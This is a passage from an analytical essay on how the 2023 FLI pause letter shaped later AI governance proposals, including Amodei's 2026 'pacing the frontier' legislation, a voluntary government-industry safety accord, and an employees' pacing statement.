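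Amodei linked to the 2023 letter and wrote that pausing or slowing AI had "made little sense back then", because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argued that models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them for alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers could learn a huge amount from current models, he argued, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A commenter Zvi quotes had come to a similar view. The commenter thought that pausing for a year at GPT-2 would have changed nothing, but that AI agents had made the best safety researchers so much faster that another six months might now decide the outcome.

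This uses Belrose's argument about feedback to support a slowdown once the models are good enough to study. The argument is probably right about alignment research, since six months with GPT-4 would have taught researchers little about swarms of agents. It is less convincing about the other work FLI wanted time for. In April 2023 FLI proposed ways to track large amounts of computing power and detect unauthorised training runs. Nobody needed a more capable model to start on those, yet in July 2026 Amodei signed a statement that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI down. Governments could have developed these tools without a pause, but they made little progress.

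Critics questioned Amodei's motives, as they had questioned Elon Musk's in 2023. They had suspected Musk of wanting time to catch up, whereas Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made the risks worse, and his argument did not depend on Amodei being insincere. He mainly questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

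The American government's first answer was close to letting it do so. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive, and wrote that the accord encouraged steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators.

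In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier as a whole. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first and its benefits were great. He also believed people could build it safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that.

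Pacing differs from pausing, but less than Amodei suggests. A company that reaches a legal speed limit has to wait, much like a company observing a pause. The main differences are that Amodei would base the wait on how fast AI is improving or what evaluators have found, and that he expects development to resume. FLI also expected it to resume, at least in the six-month version of its request.

### Direct influence and resemblance

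The letter's influence is easiest to show where later writers mention it. The organiser of the forum debate mentioned it, the Anthropic researcher defined his policy against the six-month proposal, and Amodei cited the letter to explain why he had disagreed with it. All three treated it as the obvious example of a call to pause, and the two who proposed their own policies rejected FLI's. Alaga and Schuett likewise presented their trigger as one of the main differences between their scheme and a general moratorium. FLI had given these writers a definite proposal to improve on, and they worked on its gaps.

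The idea of stopping after a failed test has origins outside the letter. Before FLI published it, the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 and OpenAI had raised the possibility of limits on the most advanced projects. People would probably have proposed conditional pauses without the letter, though perhaps with less urgency and fewer readers.

The connection to the 2026 employees' statement is harder to establish, because the statement does not mention the letter. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Tallinn had used the same idea to defend the pause letter in 2023, but it is a standard term in game theory and Schulman may have found it elsewhere. The better evidence is the choice of the word "pacing", which Zvi thought was one of the statement's cleverest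 moves because it set the proposal apart from earlier calls for a pause, slowdown or shutdown. If the employees chose it for that reason, they had learned from how people received those campaigns, of which FLI's was the best known but not the only one.
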